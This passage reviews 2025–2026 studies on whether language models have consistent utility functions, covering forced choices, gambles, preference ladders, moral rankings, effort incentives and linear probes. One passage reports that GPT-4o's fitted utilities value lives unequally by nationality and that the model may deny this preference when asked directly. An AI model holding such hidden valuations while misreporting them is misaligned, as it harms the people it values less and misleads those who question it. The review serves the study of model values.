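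A forced choice between nearly tied options also may not reveal a preference. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. It took the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference, and they count the two orders together as an even split. This made the fitted functions more accurate. But GPT-4o might instead find $3,000 and the car incomparable, and it could then keep answering "A" even if the money increased slightly.

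Outcomes of the form "N lives saved in this country" needed even fewer numbers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the formula a × ln(N) + b often fits a model's utilities for these outcomes very well, so two numbers per country cover any number of lives. The fitted curves imply that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if someone asks directly.

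### Choices between gambles

For a cardinal utility function, the utility of a lottery has to equal the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by including lotteries among the options and fitting a utility to each one. The gap between the fitted utility and the average was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was weaker, at −0.68, when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, as with "a Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028", where the outcomes are wins by individual candidates.

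In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models and found that they also met the conditions of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B nearly always chose the option with the higher average payout. Such a model would turn down a guaranteed $5 for a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average.

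Prompts easily changed this preference. Tak and colleagues described the model's utility for money as x^ρ and found ρ close to 1. When a prompt told the model to act as if it were afraid, ρ fell. If ρ is ½, for example, the certain $5 is worth √5, or about 2.2, and the gamble is worth 0.1 × √100 = 1, so the model should take the $5. Even a prompt for mild fear made models refuse every gamble. A single function can't describe the model's choices across such prompts unless it takes the emotion as an input.

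Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, this time without reasoning. They described each model's preferences with a single number, β:

utility = average return − β × (average return² + standard deviation²)

Suppose portfolio A has an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 12% and 20%. With percentages written as decimals, A is worth 0.05 − 0.0125β and B is worth 0.12 − 0.0544β. A model should choose A if its β is above about 1.67 and B if its β is lower. An observer who knows β can therefore use the formula to predict the model's choice between any two portfolios.

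All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so an investor's portfolio could depend on which company's model they used. The models made transitive or nearly transitive choices and rejected portfolios with both a lower return and more risk. But moving a portfolio within the menu could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two over the other. These shifts rarely changed which portfolio the model chose unless it was close to indifferent. The models' rankings were therefore more reliable than the strength of their preferences, which a cardinal utility function also has to represent.

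### Does the ranking extend to better and worse versions?

If a model prefers a flat with a small balcony to a flat near work, it should also prefer the same flat with a large balcony to the flat near work. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea in *Incoherent Values?* to test whether models' preferences extend to new cases.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing one property. After checks by people and by another language model, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. Each model compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 series of seven win rates for each model. A series passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next better one.

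| Model | Series that passed, reasoning off | Series that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped at all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with it. Larger models didn't always do better, since the mini version of GPT-5.4 outperformed the full version with reasoning on or off. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model on a larger one's outputs may make the small one more consistent, but they didn't test this.

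When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, yet only 41.3% of its series passed, so its preferences among the steps didn't fully carry over to comparisons with other things.

The test is strict, because a series fails if a better step wins even one fewer of its 20 comparisons than the step below it. Most series rose overall, and a curve that never falls fitted them closely. Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether knowing the step helped predict choices they had held back, and it did for 95.1% of ladders. The two measures can differ widely. For GLM-4.5 Base, a version trained only to predict text, knowing the step helped for 99% of ladders, but only 10.1% of series passed the strict test.

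These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 usually differ a lot in value, while neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly. Brocai and Becker's judges also made most of their inconsistent choices between close options. So a utility function can be good at predicting whether a model would choose an end to poverty over a kayak, even if it can't reliably predict whether a slightly better kayak would change the model's choice between the kayak and some third option.

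### Rankings that appear only on average

Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options before fitting a function. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show that averaging can produce a ranking that isn't present in the separate answers.

They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty, sanctity or not causing physical harm, and asked which violation was worse. There were seven principles, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, so each model had twelve sets of choices. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model, without letting it reason, and applied three tests:

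| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| A single ranking predicts the more likely answer for every pair | 36 |
| A single ranking predicts an answer with at least 90% probability for every pair | 8 |
| The probabilities could come from a mixture of several rankings | 13 |

The best model was GPT-5.2, which passed the first test on ten of its twelve sets and the second on six.

Thirty-six of the 60 sets fit a ranking, far more than chance would produce. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, only about one set in 416 would fit. But reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

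When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted a ranking. In all four rankings, physical harm was the worst violation and loyalty violations were the least bad. For three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's separate sets.

This criticism applies only partly to Mazeika and colleagues, because they averaged repeated answers about the same two outcomes, while Wasson and colleagues also averaged over different stories. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same in seven languages, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long programming tasks. But their function describes a model's average choice over both orders of the options, so a user who asks once, in one order, may get a different answer.

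### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

People usually make some effort to get what they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether this holds for language models.

They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and US political policies. The fitted functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. Within a single religion, country or species, the utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved. (A fitted function smooths out small reversals of the kind that Ajayi and colleagues counted.)

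Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which didn't see the promised outcome, judged which text was better. Zhou and Ackerman ran 8,400 such comparisons and used the same method to test three other changes to the prompt:

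| First version of the prompt | Second version | Wins for the first, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model prefers | Promises an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make its best effort | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises to fund something harmful | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any combination of model and task, and the judges called a tie in more than half of the comparisons. Larger differences in utility didn't change this, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The models could have written better texts, since they did when urged to in the prompt.

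Zhou and Ackerman also compared preferred outcomes with no outcome at all, and found that even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't improve the models' work. This comparison addresses the possible objection that the low-ranked outcomes weren't bad enough. In three of the four areas, even the worst outcome saved a life, though it could be a cockroach's, so the models were mostly choosing between good and better outcomes. Harmful outcomes did make the work worse, but Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect may come from safety training rather than from the model's ranking of outcomes.

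The results don't rule out that preferences affect behaviour. Preferences may matter more when a model is choosing what to do than when it is deciding how well to do it. A professional translator, for example, may care deeply about pandas and still translate no better when a client promises to save some. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did a task.

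### Is anything like a utility function stored?

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. As a model processes the description of an outcome, each layer produces a long list of numbers. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the outcome's fitted utility. The probe predicted choices hardly better than chance in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, but nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices in Llama-3.3-70B.

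If the larger model uses such a sum when it chooses, it has a compact utility function, since one fixed set of weights can score any outcome someone can describe. But a probe shows only that the model contains the information, not that it uses it. A network trained on millions of opinions about pandas and cockroaches probably contains information about how much people like each, whether or not this affects its own choices. Researchers could test whether the model uses the information by changing the numbers the probe reads and checking whether the model's choices change.

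Buchanan and Foster treat the scores a language model computes for "A" and "B" just before it answers as the model's utilities. A larger difference between the scores makes the higher-scoring answer more likely. But any language model computes such scores for any prompt, even if its choices follow no pattern. The scores work as a utility function only if the difference between two options stays the same from one menu to another, and Buchanan and Foster found that it can change when an option moves to a different position or a third option is added. The model seems to work out a value for each option in its context instead of looking up a stored one.

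Retraining gives some evidence that the choices share a common source. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its answers to open-ended questions matched its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training, and its new highest-utility option 30.0% of the time afterwards. This suggests that the open-ended answers partly followed the change, although some would have matched anyway because the old and new preferences overlapped so much.

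Defenders of the view that models have utility functions can point out that people also contradict themselves when choosing between options they value about equally, and change their answers when someone rewords a question. Economists still describe people with utility functions, and 92% or 94% accuracy on new pairs would be a good result for a human subject. For "behaviorists" in Lopez-Wild's sense, who treat a utility function as a description of preferences, it doesn't matter whether the network stores one.

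The sceptic's best reply is that the behaviourist has to count all of the model's behaviour, including essays, answers to a reworded question and comparisons with a slightly better kayak. Fitted functions describe these less well than they describe the forced choices they were fitted to. A fitted function can reliably predict which of two clearly different outcomes a model will pick, but the evidence so far doesn't justify using it to predict what the model will do when nobody is asking it to choose.
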